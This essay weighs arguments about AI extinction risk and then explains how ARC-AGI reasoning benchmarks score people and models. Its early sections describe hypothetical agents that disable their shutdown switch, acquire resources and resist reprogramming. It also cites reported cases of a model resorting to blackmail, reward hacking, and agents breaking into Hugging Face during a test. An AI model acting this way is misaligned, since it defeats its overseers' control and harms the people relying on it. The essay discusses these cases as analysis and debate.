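Pinker also doubts that a machine would want to dominate. In an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". He seems to hold the same view now. On 29 September, IT之家 published a Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on his letter, according to which he thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Male apes compete for rank because this helped their ancestors leave more offspring, and language models have no such ancestors.

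People who fear AI mostly agree that intelligence and motives are separate. Their orthogonality thesis holds that a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine power-hungry or kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of their case for doom.

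Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had missed the other side's argument, which is that a machine would seek power as a means to its goal even if it had no urge for power. This is called instrumental convergence. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* defines it as the idea that a superintelligence will seek more resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, and that humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Similarly, a chess program that has learned only from wins and losses will still protect its queen, because nearly every winning plan goes better with one.

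The argument about shutdown works the same way. Suppose a company tells an agent to make as many of 1,000 deliveries as it can, but its operators plan to switch it off after 600. If the agent tries to disable the switch and succeeds, it makes all 1,000. If it tries and fails, the operators notice and stop it after 100. If an attempt has probability q of succeeding, the expected number of deliveries is 1,000q + 100(1 − q), which is more than 600 when q is above about 56%. An agent with the goal of writing sonnets or curing patients would have a similar reason to stay switched on. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computers, because a larger budget allows every plan that a smaller one does, and some others.

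The argument does not assume that machines will change their goals, though some sceptics describe it that way. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that people in "doomer circles" think machines may reprogram themselves to adopt new goals. The delivery agent keeps the goal the company gave it, and it has a reason to resist reprogramming, since a version of itself with another goal would deliver less. Other sceptics object that machines have no minds, but the argument does not require them to. Breakthrough Journal's essay, which is wary of talk about machine motives, finds little evidence that the agents in July's break-in at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. The chess program also lacks volition in that sense, yet it takes its opponent's pieces.

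One better objection is that the calculation depends on the agent wanting to make "as many as possible" deliveries. An agent with the goal of making 600 deliveries and then stopping has no reason to touch the switch. Most human wants are limited in this way, which helps explain why most clever people don't try to rule the world, even though they could all use more power. People who worry about AI answer that a limited goal can still require more resources than the agent has, and that the agent might keep gathering them to make sure it completes all 600 deliveries. But this is a weaker reason than the original one, and a small penalty for each extra precaution would cancel it.

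Another objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. Even if most possible goals favour resistance to shutdown, the few that companies try to train into their products, such as doing as the user asks and accepting correction, may not. The reply is that training may not reliably produce those goals. Mounk's interview with Soares discusses a system that in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway. Soares's explanation is that engineers grow a system through training rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it can end up with aims they never asked for. If he is right, a developer's good intentions do little to ensure that a system has the intended goals. But the argument also needs the unwanted aims to be open-ended, which doesn't follow from his explanation.

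Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret than either side suggests. Sceptics point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and almost never catch it plotting against humanity. In the delivery example, however, an agent with a 30% chance of beating the switch cooperates, while an agent with the same goal and a 90% chance does not. Both sides would expect weak systems to behave well, so their good behaviour is poor evidence against the argument. But this also makes the worried side's theory hard to test before it matters. Small versions of the feared behaviour, such as an agent getting round a restriction to finish a task, are therefore stronger evidence than a general record of good behaviour.

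### The paperclip story

The best-known illustration of this is Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everyone into paper clips. Its owners want as many clips as possible, so it acquires factories and raw materials and prevents anyone from switching it off, because a shutdown would mean fewer clips. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that people in the "doomer" camp often cite the story to explain why a machine wouldn't need malice to kill everyone.

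According to IT之家's summary, Pinker objects to the assumption that a system would pursue a single goal at the expense of everything else. He argues that real systems have to balance many considerations, and that a company that wanted paper clips would also want to obey the law and keep its customers alive.

However, having several goals would not by itself make the machine safe. One that maximised both paper clips and staples would be no safer than one that maximised only paper clips. Either would give up anything outside its goals to get a little more of what they include. People would be safe if their survival were among the goals and counted for enough, or if each additional unit of a thing counted for less than the one before. A system that balances many human concerns might well meet one of those conditions, and Pinker's objection has force against the single-minded machine in the story.

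The objection has more force against the paper clip story as a description of today's AI. Language models learn from an enormous range of human writing, and developers then train them on many kinds of task. No single quantity like a count of paper clips governs everything such a model does. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a trick to raise its score, comes closest, but it is far from a machine using up the planet. The story is still a good answer to the idea that a machine must hate people to harm them, but it is weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

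### Pinker's concessions and Alexander's 20%

According to IT之家's summary, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race come from the circles that have always warned about AI's risks.

He does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously as dangers. The first two are misuse by people. The third could mean accidents or loss of human control, and it brings him closer to Alexander than the tone of their letters suggests, because unrestrained agents are a worry only if they can do damage without a lust for domination. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, clear accountability and human control, and he thinks talk of doomsday does nothing to bring this about. He rejects the prediction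 of extinction, but he does not support the wider conclusion that AI is not a serious threat.

In June 2026, Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%, according to the same summary. He wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote of "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" that AI might turn against humanity catastrophically, and he also thought that people might gradually fade into the background as kings and nobles did. New Humanist reports a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years.

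The arguments about intelligence and goals help to explain why informed people's estimates differ so much, though none of them yields a number like 20%. Suppose that extinction requires four steps: machines become far more capable than people, they pursue aims that conflict with human survival, people fail to stop them, and everyone dies rather than only losing control. Someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 20%, while someone who gives each step 30% arrives at less than 1%. Alexander does not present his estimate this way, and real estimates would vary from step to step. Pinker's objections to the single scale of intelligence bear mainly on the first step, and his objections about motives bear on the second. The third depends less on what intelligence is than on how quickly AI spreads and how much control people give it.

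## Whether the warnings are hype, and whether AI will spread slowly

Some sceptics hardly discuss what machines can do. They argue that the people who warn of human extinction profit from the fear, that the warnings distract from harm AI already does, that nobody can test the warnings, or that society will take up AI slowly enough to cope. These arguments, too, could persist even if AI came to reason in the abstract as well as humans do.

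### Whether the industry profits from fear

The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that AI companies have set the terms of the debate. He says they have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of human extinction add to it. He thinks enthusiasts and "doomers" are closer than they look, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Ball thinks journalists believe people from the industry and ignore the critics or treat them as a token opposition.

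*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) tries to reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with people who worry about extinction. It explains how fear of extinction could benefit AI companies by helping them shape regulation in their favour, making their jobs sound important to recruits, and suggesting to investors that their products will be extremely powerful. News outlets gain too, because predictions of doom attract readers.

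Many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell, which would be surprising if they were mainly advertising. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signatories included academics, politicians and people from civil society as well as executives. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the paper isn't neutral.) Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic.

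Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the US financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that profited from fear would have little reason to block such reports, although it might still prefer vague talk of AI's great power to specific reports of faults. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, at about the time the warnings spread. But they think it is more likely that the release of ChatGPT led to both the funding and the warnings than that one led to the other.

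Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The decision is hard to explain as marketing, because delaying a model costs more than issuing a warning. But a company would also hold back a model that it expected to cause embarrassment or lawsuits, so the delay is better evidence that OpenAI feared accidents or a loss of control than that it feared extinction.

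All this counts against the cynical version of the hype argument, in which people issue warnings they don't believe. Ball's version is less cynical. He thinks the technology companies now seem to believe the myth themselves. Coxon's resignation shows that he is sincere, but resignations can't refute Ball's version, because sincere people can pick up mistaken assumptions from their colleagues, and so can academics who read the same books.

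Even if Ball is right about where the belief came from, it could still be true. A speaker's motive affects how strongly a statement counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a company would issue the same warning either way. The warning should leave her estimate at 10%, not lower it to zero. If she thought a resignation was five times as likely if the danger were real, hearing of one would raise her estimate from 10% to about 36%. Five is probably too high, because among thousands of employees a few would leave in alarm even if there were no danger, and newspapers report on those who leave, not on those who stay.

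Reassurances from people with a commercial interest in AI deserve the same skepticism. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI, when he said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention. LeCun and the founders of Mechanize also have companies to promote.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Prospect reports that Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wants regulators to govern "the technology in front of us" and thinks a "future fantasy" keeps them from doing so. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes his complaint that work on AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, goes further and calls the extinction narrative a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. These critics worry about harms such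 as biased decisions, misinformation, and loss of privacy, so many of them reject the prediction of extinction but accept that AI is dangerous in other ways. Ball also lists havoc caused by malicious actors among the real risks, with bioweapons as a possible though difficult case.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

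The catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

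So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias. But Stilgoe's complaint is mainly about regulators, and a survey of this kind can't settle that. A participant can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

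There is less evidence on institutions. Häggström notes that extinction warnings could divert attention from other AI issues or increase the total attention AI receives, and that only evidence can show which. He cites a 2023 study in which Grunewald found that the field of AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after that spring's big open letters on AI risk. But ChatGPT was making everything about AI more prominent at the time, so the ethicists might have gained even more without the letters. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If the distraction argument were right, we would expect the reverse, but this is one state in one year. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that priorities can conflict to some extent. For example, removing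 biased and toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

People who fear extinction may have their own reason to talk about present harms, which may hold the public's attention better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

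Häggström, who sides with the AI safety researchers, makes the more basic objection that the distraction argument assumes the danger of extinction is negligible but can't show that it is. If the danger is negligible, even a little attention to it is too much. But if the chance of extinction is 10%, the critics are asking people to look away from the largest risk there is.

### Whether anyone can test the warnings

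In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that models trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They argue that a theory about the results of training should predict something about current models.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so these cases fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would let us suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone.

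The cookie comparison is a bit unfair. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people in general, and nobody has selected him for seeming harmless. A job applicant is a closer match, since good manners at an interview are weak evidence of how he will behave in the job. But an employer can still learn about him by watching what he does when manners bring no reward, and researchers can do something similar with a model. Without such tests, a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour gains no support from either.

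To change their minds, Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence that today's training methods produce alien motives. They say the theory would naturally predict that ordinary models would be caught plotting against humanity. Their trust in gradual correction also depends on gradual progress. They compare the AI of the coming years to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't easily take over the world. A sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones would skip that middle stage.

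Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never making a clear prediction in advance. But the theory seems to imply that if training can't reliably instil the intended aims, faults should become harder to repair as models become more capable. Barnett and colleagues point to the opposite trend from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as models became much more controllable. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 goes against that trend, but they had also predicted a stage at which AI would resist control in some circumstances. A single incident fits both views, so the trend over several generations of models is more informative. Their own forecast, that people will correct the faults in time, also can't be confirmed in advance, because it concerns machines that nobody has built yet.

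In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published five days after their essay, El Louadi (2025) is more specific. He names three things that the case for extinction requires and that, he writes, nobody had seen by November 2025: sustained self-improvement by an AI system, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. To meet his standard for self-improvement, a model would have to devise and deploy a new kind of architecture that its makers had not supplied, keep improving instead of levelling off after a cycle or two, and need less human effort for each advance than for the last. He treats the absence of these three things as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, so seeing them should raise it.

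This answers the charge of untestability better than most people on either side do. His evidence that progress has been smooth is weaker. He plots a steadily falling error rate and finds no sign of acceleration, but he calculates most of that line from the growth of computing power C instead of measuring it. His formula has the form L = aC^(−b), where L is the model's error. If C grows by the same percentage every year, log L must fall in a straight line however the models actually perform, so the plot could not have shown acceleration. He also observes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

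His record also ends in November 2025. Arvind Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, that people should take AI self-improvement seriously. He is a computer scientist at Princeton, and his best-known work shows that he is not an alarmist.

### Whether society will adopt AI slowly

That work is *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They don't predict that AI's abilities will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people shouldn't accept their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or reject it if a breakthrough came the next day.

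They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method or ability, such as the large language model. Developers then build products on it, such as a code editor that writes programs or, in Jotwell's example, a better tool for legal research. In early adoption, individuals learn what the product is good for and change how they work. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations and professions reorganise around the product, and laws are changed to fit it. Adaptation can take decades because it often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

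If the four stages took two, three, five and fifteen years, one after the other, a machine that made the invention instantaneous would cut the total from 25 years to 23. That is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect even self-improving AI to transform society overnight. In practice the stages overlap, and AI might speed up the later ones too, so the total could fall further.

They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. In 2024, 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Prospect gives the example of radiology. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists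 than it did then.

Newer figures fit a gradual spread, though perhaps not one that takes many decades. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. If it follows the S-shaped curv​e common for new technologies, with the fastest growth in the middle, it would reach half in late 2029. But a firm can count as a user because someone drafts emails with a chatbot, even if the firm hasn't reorganised its business. The figures measure the third of the four stages and are weak evidence about adaptation. Small firms also greatly outnumber large ones, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI could be quite different.

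Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the framework in 2026 and become more explicit about what could invalidate it. Narayanan said in his keynote that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. *At a glance* lists an August essay on two case studies, which concludes that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study self-improvement and the pace of adoption. They still expect human and organisational change to set the speed, but they call the present a turbulent period and say institutions need serious reform to get through it.

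Slow adoption would probably do most to reduce the danger of accidents. If a hospital spends five years trying out a system in one department, it can find the faults before other hospitals depend on the same software. Regulators and insurers also get time to learn.

Slow adoption would do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal with a capable model doesn't need an organization's approval to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of users almost at once, and one malicious user may be enough to cause harm. Slow adoption could even help attackers if banks and power companies take years to start using AI to find security flaws in their own systems.

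Slow adoption only partly reduces the risk from loss of human control. It limits the harm because a rogue system can do more damage when people have already connected it to payments, factories and power grids. But the framework assumes that risks arise when companies deploy AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, without any customer having to adopt them first.

Whether slow adoption would reduce the risk of human extinction depends on how extinction would happen. If a superintelligence depended on human industry, as the Live Science article suggests, slow adoption would prolong that dependence. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this dependence would hold it back, because it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it needed. An engineered pandemic would not depend on adoption. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*,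 a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they say that the division of labour between people and machines in their account of human control does not apply to superintelligence, because they find the usual idea of it incoherent. But in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats were a valid thing to worry about and that he was glad people were doing research on them.

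## How people and machines compare on tests of abstract reasoning

Researchers have built tests of abstract reasoning, so the claim that AI lacks humanlike abstract reasoning is easier to check than most claims in this debate. In March 2026 the top model scored 0.5% on the newest version of the best-known test, and people remained far ahead until the middle of the year. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Even the lower score is probably higher than the average person would get.

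### What counts as abstract reasoning

Abstract reasoning means finding a rule from a few examples and applying it to a case that looks different. Each part of this definition excludes an easier way to succeed. A learner with a million examples can succeed by matching each new case to an old one. A learner who is told the rule only has to follow it. If the new case looks just like the examples, copying may be enough.

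Abstract reasoning is different from knowledge and from practised skill. A chemist who remembers that sodium reacts with water is using knowledge. Someone who has solved a thousand sudokus uses practised skill on the next one, but her first took more abstract reasoning because she hadn't yet learned the techniques. So whether a puzzle tests abstract reasoning depends partly on what the solver has done before. This makes it difficult to compare people with machines, because a language model may have trained on more puzzles than any person could see in a lifetime.

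François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence in terms of learning in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills instead of by how well it does any particular task. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one reached that level after 200 games and the other after 20,000. By Chollet's standard, the first is more intelligent, as far as chess can show.

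Chollet and his colleagues turned the idea into ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe its target as generalisation to new tasks, "as opposed to skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance". A fair comparison requires everyone to start with roughly the same knowledge, so the puzzles are meant to need only core knowledge. This is a term from developmental psychology for ideas that people have before any schooling, such as that objects hold together and persist when hidden, that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games in version 3 contain no words, digits or conventions such as green for "go".

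The list of core knowledge may be too short. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several of the grid puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which the list omits. This hardly affects the comparison between adults and language models, since both have those concepts, but it weakens the claim that the puzzles need nothing beyond core knowledge.

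### The grid puzzles

Version 1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule for turning one grid into another, and shows a few example pairs, usually between two and six. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A simple puzzle of this type might have three examples, all on a black background:

- The first grid contains a blue line of four cells, a red pair and a single green cell. Afterwards only the blue line is left.
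- The first grid contains a yellow line of five cells and a blue pair. Afterwards only the yellow line is left.
- The first grid contains a solid red square, three cells by three, and a blue line of five cells. Afterwards only the red square is left.

The new grid contains a green ring of twelve cells, an orange block of eight and a single red cell.

The hidden rule is to keep the shape with the most cells, so the answer is the green ring on its own. "Keep the blue shape" fits the first example but not the second. "Keep the longest shape" fits the first two but not the third, where the blue line is longer than the square. None of the examples has a ring like the one in the new grid. Their only green cell disappears, so a solver who had noticed only which colours tend to survive would get the new grid wrong.

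Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Many of its puzzles require several steps in order, or use a shape as a symbol for something else. For example, a rule might be to keep the largest shape, drop it to the bottom of the grid, and repaint it in a colour that depends on the number of other shapes. Each step is easy, but the solver sees only the combined result. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, people spend on average about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on a version 2 puzzle.

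### Games without instructions

Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes between the player's moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

A game might open with a white block, a wall with a gap in it, and a row of yellow dots. The player presses a key, the block moves up, and one of the dots vanishes. Another vanishes on the next move, so the dots probably limit the number of moves. The block can't get through the gap until it touches a blue tile and turns blue. When it passes through, the level ends. After a dozen moves the player has a theory of what the dots, tile and gap do, and what the goal is. The next level might have two tiles and two gaps, and the player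 has to work out which tile goes with which gap.

There are 135 games, each with at least six levels. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses 55 to test companies' models and keeps the remaining 55 for a contest. The first level of each game is easy on purpose, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

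The report lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it. Only modelling and one part of goal-setting, guessing what counts as a win, are abstract reasoning in the narrow sense. A system that is good at finding rules could still fail because it explores badly or forgets what it has seen. Low scores on version 3 were therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than low scores on the grid puzzles had been. But a high score is hard to get without being able to find rules.

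### How moves become a score

The score for version 3 depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with a person who is also seeing the game for the first time. If the reference person finishes a level in h moves and the AI in a moves, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the person needed 10 moves and the AI needed 20, the AI scores (10/20)² = 25%. If the AI needed 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for any length of time before each one. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error scores poorly. The two leading entries in a 2025 preview contest had relied on it, trying as many moves as they could to find a winning combination.

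The 1% example wouldn't arise in official tests, because ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many moves as the median person. On a level that takes the median person ten moves, an AI that hasn't finished after 50 moves scores zero, and the lowest score for finishing is 4%.

Capping the ratio at 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The report's text limits the score for a level to 115%, but its equation squares the capped ratio, which allows about 132%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100% either way, so the difference only affects how far a fast level can make up for a slow one.

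Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with six levels the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the sixth for 6/21. The levels come in a fixed order, and an AI that gets stuck gets nothing for the rest. Suppose the reference person needs 10 moves for each level, while an AI finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 moves and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Although it completed half of the levels, its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%)/21, or about 8%.

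By the same arithmetic, an AI that finished only the first level of every six-level game, in three times as many moves as the reference person, would score about 0.5%, the same as the best model at launch in March 2026. Such an AI is bad at these games, but its score doesn't mean it has one two-hundredth of a person's reasoning ability.

### What people score

Coverage of version 3, such as TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), often compared a human score of 100% with a machine score of less than 1%. The 100% means that for every game, at least two people finished all the levels on their first try. About ten people tried each game, and the designers revised or left out any game that fewer than two of them finished. Because the games were chosen this way, the human score could not have been lower than 100%.

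Humans as a group can solve 100% of the games even if most people fail most of them. If ten people each tried the same ten games and each solved only two (20%), with the successes spread evenly, each game would still be solved by two people.

The real testers did better than that. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of fourteen solved the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games under the scoring formula. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but it worked from ARC Prize's published logs, and 48% is plausible if 42% of attempts ended in a complete solution. The private games are harder for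 people as well, so the average there is probably lower.

These figures reflect effort as well as ability. ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute test session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They could spend at least 20 minutes on a game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people seem to have given up early. A more determined group would probably have scored higher.

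To choose the formula's reference person for each level, ARC Prize ranks by number of moves only the people who completed it. It takes the middle person, or whichever of the middle two used more moves if an even number of people finished. In one public game, only two of twelve players reached the end, so the reference for its last level is one of those two. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical successful player, a much higher standard than the average tester met.

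At launch the standard was even higher, because the reference was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed this in April 2026 after finding that a lucky early choice could decide the reference on at least one level. It also raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so the 0.5% for March was recalculated.

Version 2 has a similar gap between the panel and the individual. ARC Prize (2025) said at its launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle within the allowed attempts. eWeek reported that test-takers averaged 60% in a study of more than 400 people. A model's score of 90% is therefore below the panel's 100% but above the individual average. The average is the better comparison for judging whether people in general reason better than machines, while the 100% is more useful for judging whether some people can still solve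 puzzles that machines can't.

### What machines score

For several years, making language models bigger did little to improve their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Special-purpose programs did better, with a best score of 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

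Version 2 brought the scores back down. When it launched, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits. The winners of that year's contest reached 24%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, well above the human average, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That score and the model's 97.5% on version 1 roughly matched the best earlier scores.

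Scores on version 3 changed little for a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The large gains came between July and September.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | 20% | *ARC-AGI-2* |
| Early 2024 | 1 | Best program | about 34% | *ARC-AGI-2* |
| December 2024 | 1 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | Willison |
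| 24 July 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | ARC Prize |
| March 2025 | 2 | Reasoning models | Single digits | ARC Prize |
| 2025 | 2 | Contest winner | 24% | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
| 24 July 2026 | 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | ARC Prize |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% (as rescored in April) | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 9 July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| 24 July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
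| 3 September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different harness | ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |

EconoTimes (2026) still gave the September figures on 28 October. Newer models have come out since Astra, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* compares them on a different index.

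### The dispute over the harness

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model each new screen during a test, sends the model's move to the game, and controls what information the model receives about earlier play. A language model keeps nothing between requests unless the harness stores the information and supplies it again.

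ARC Prize had good reasons to keep its harness plain. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run its own code to search through its past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores from a purpose-built harness mostly measure its builders' ingenuity. Scores on the public games are especially easy to inflate. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human solutions, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% from July 2026 by a system designed for these games.

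On 29 July OpenAI argued that the official harness severely handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. Some levels take a person around 50 moves, and on those the model would have lost the earliest screens before it finished.

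OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The new score is still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder private games, so the two models' scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it, although some coverage implied this.

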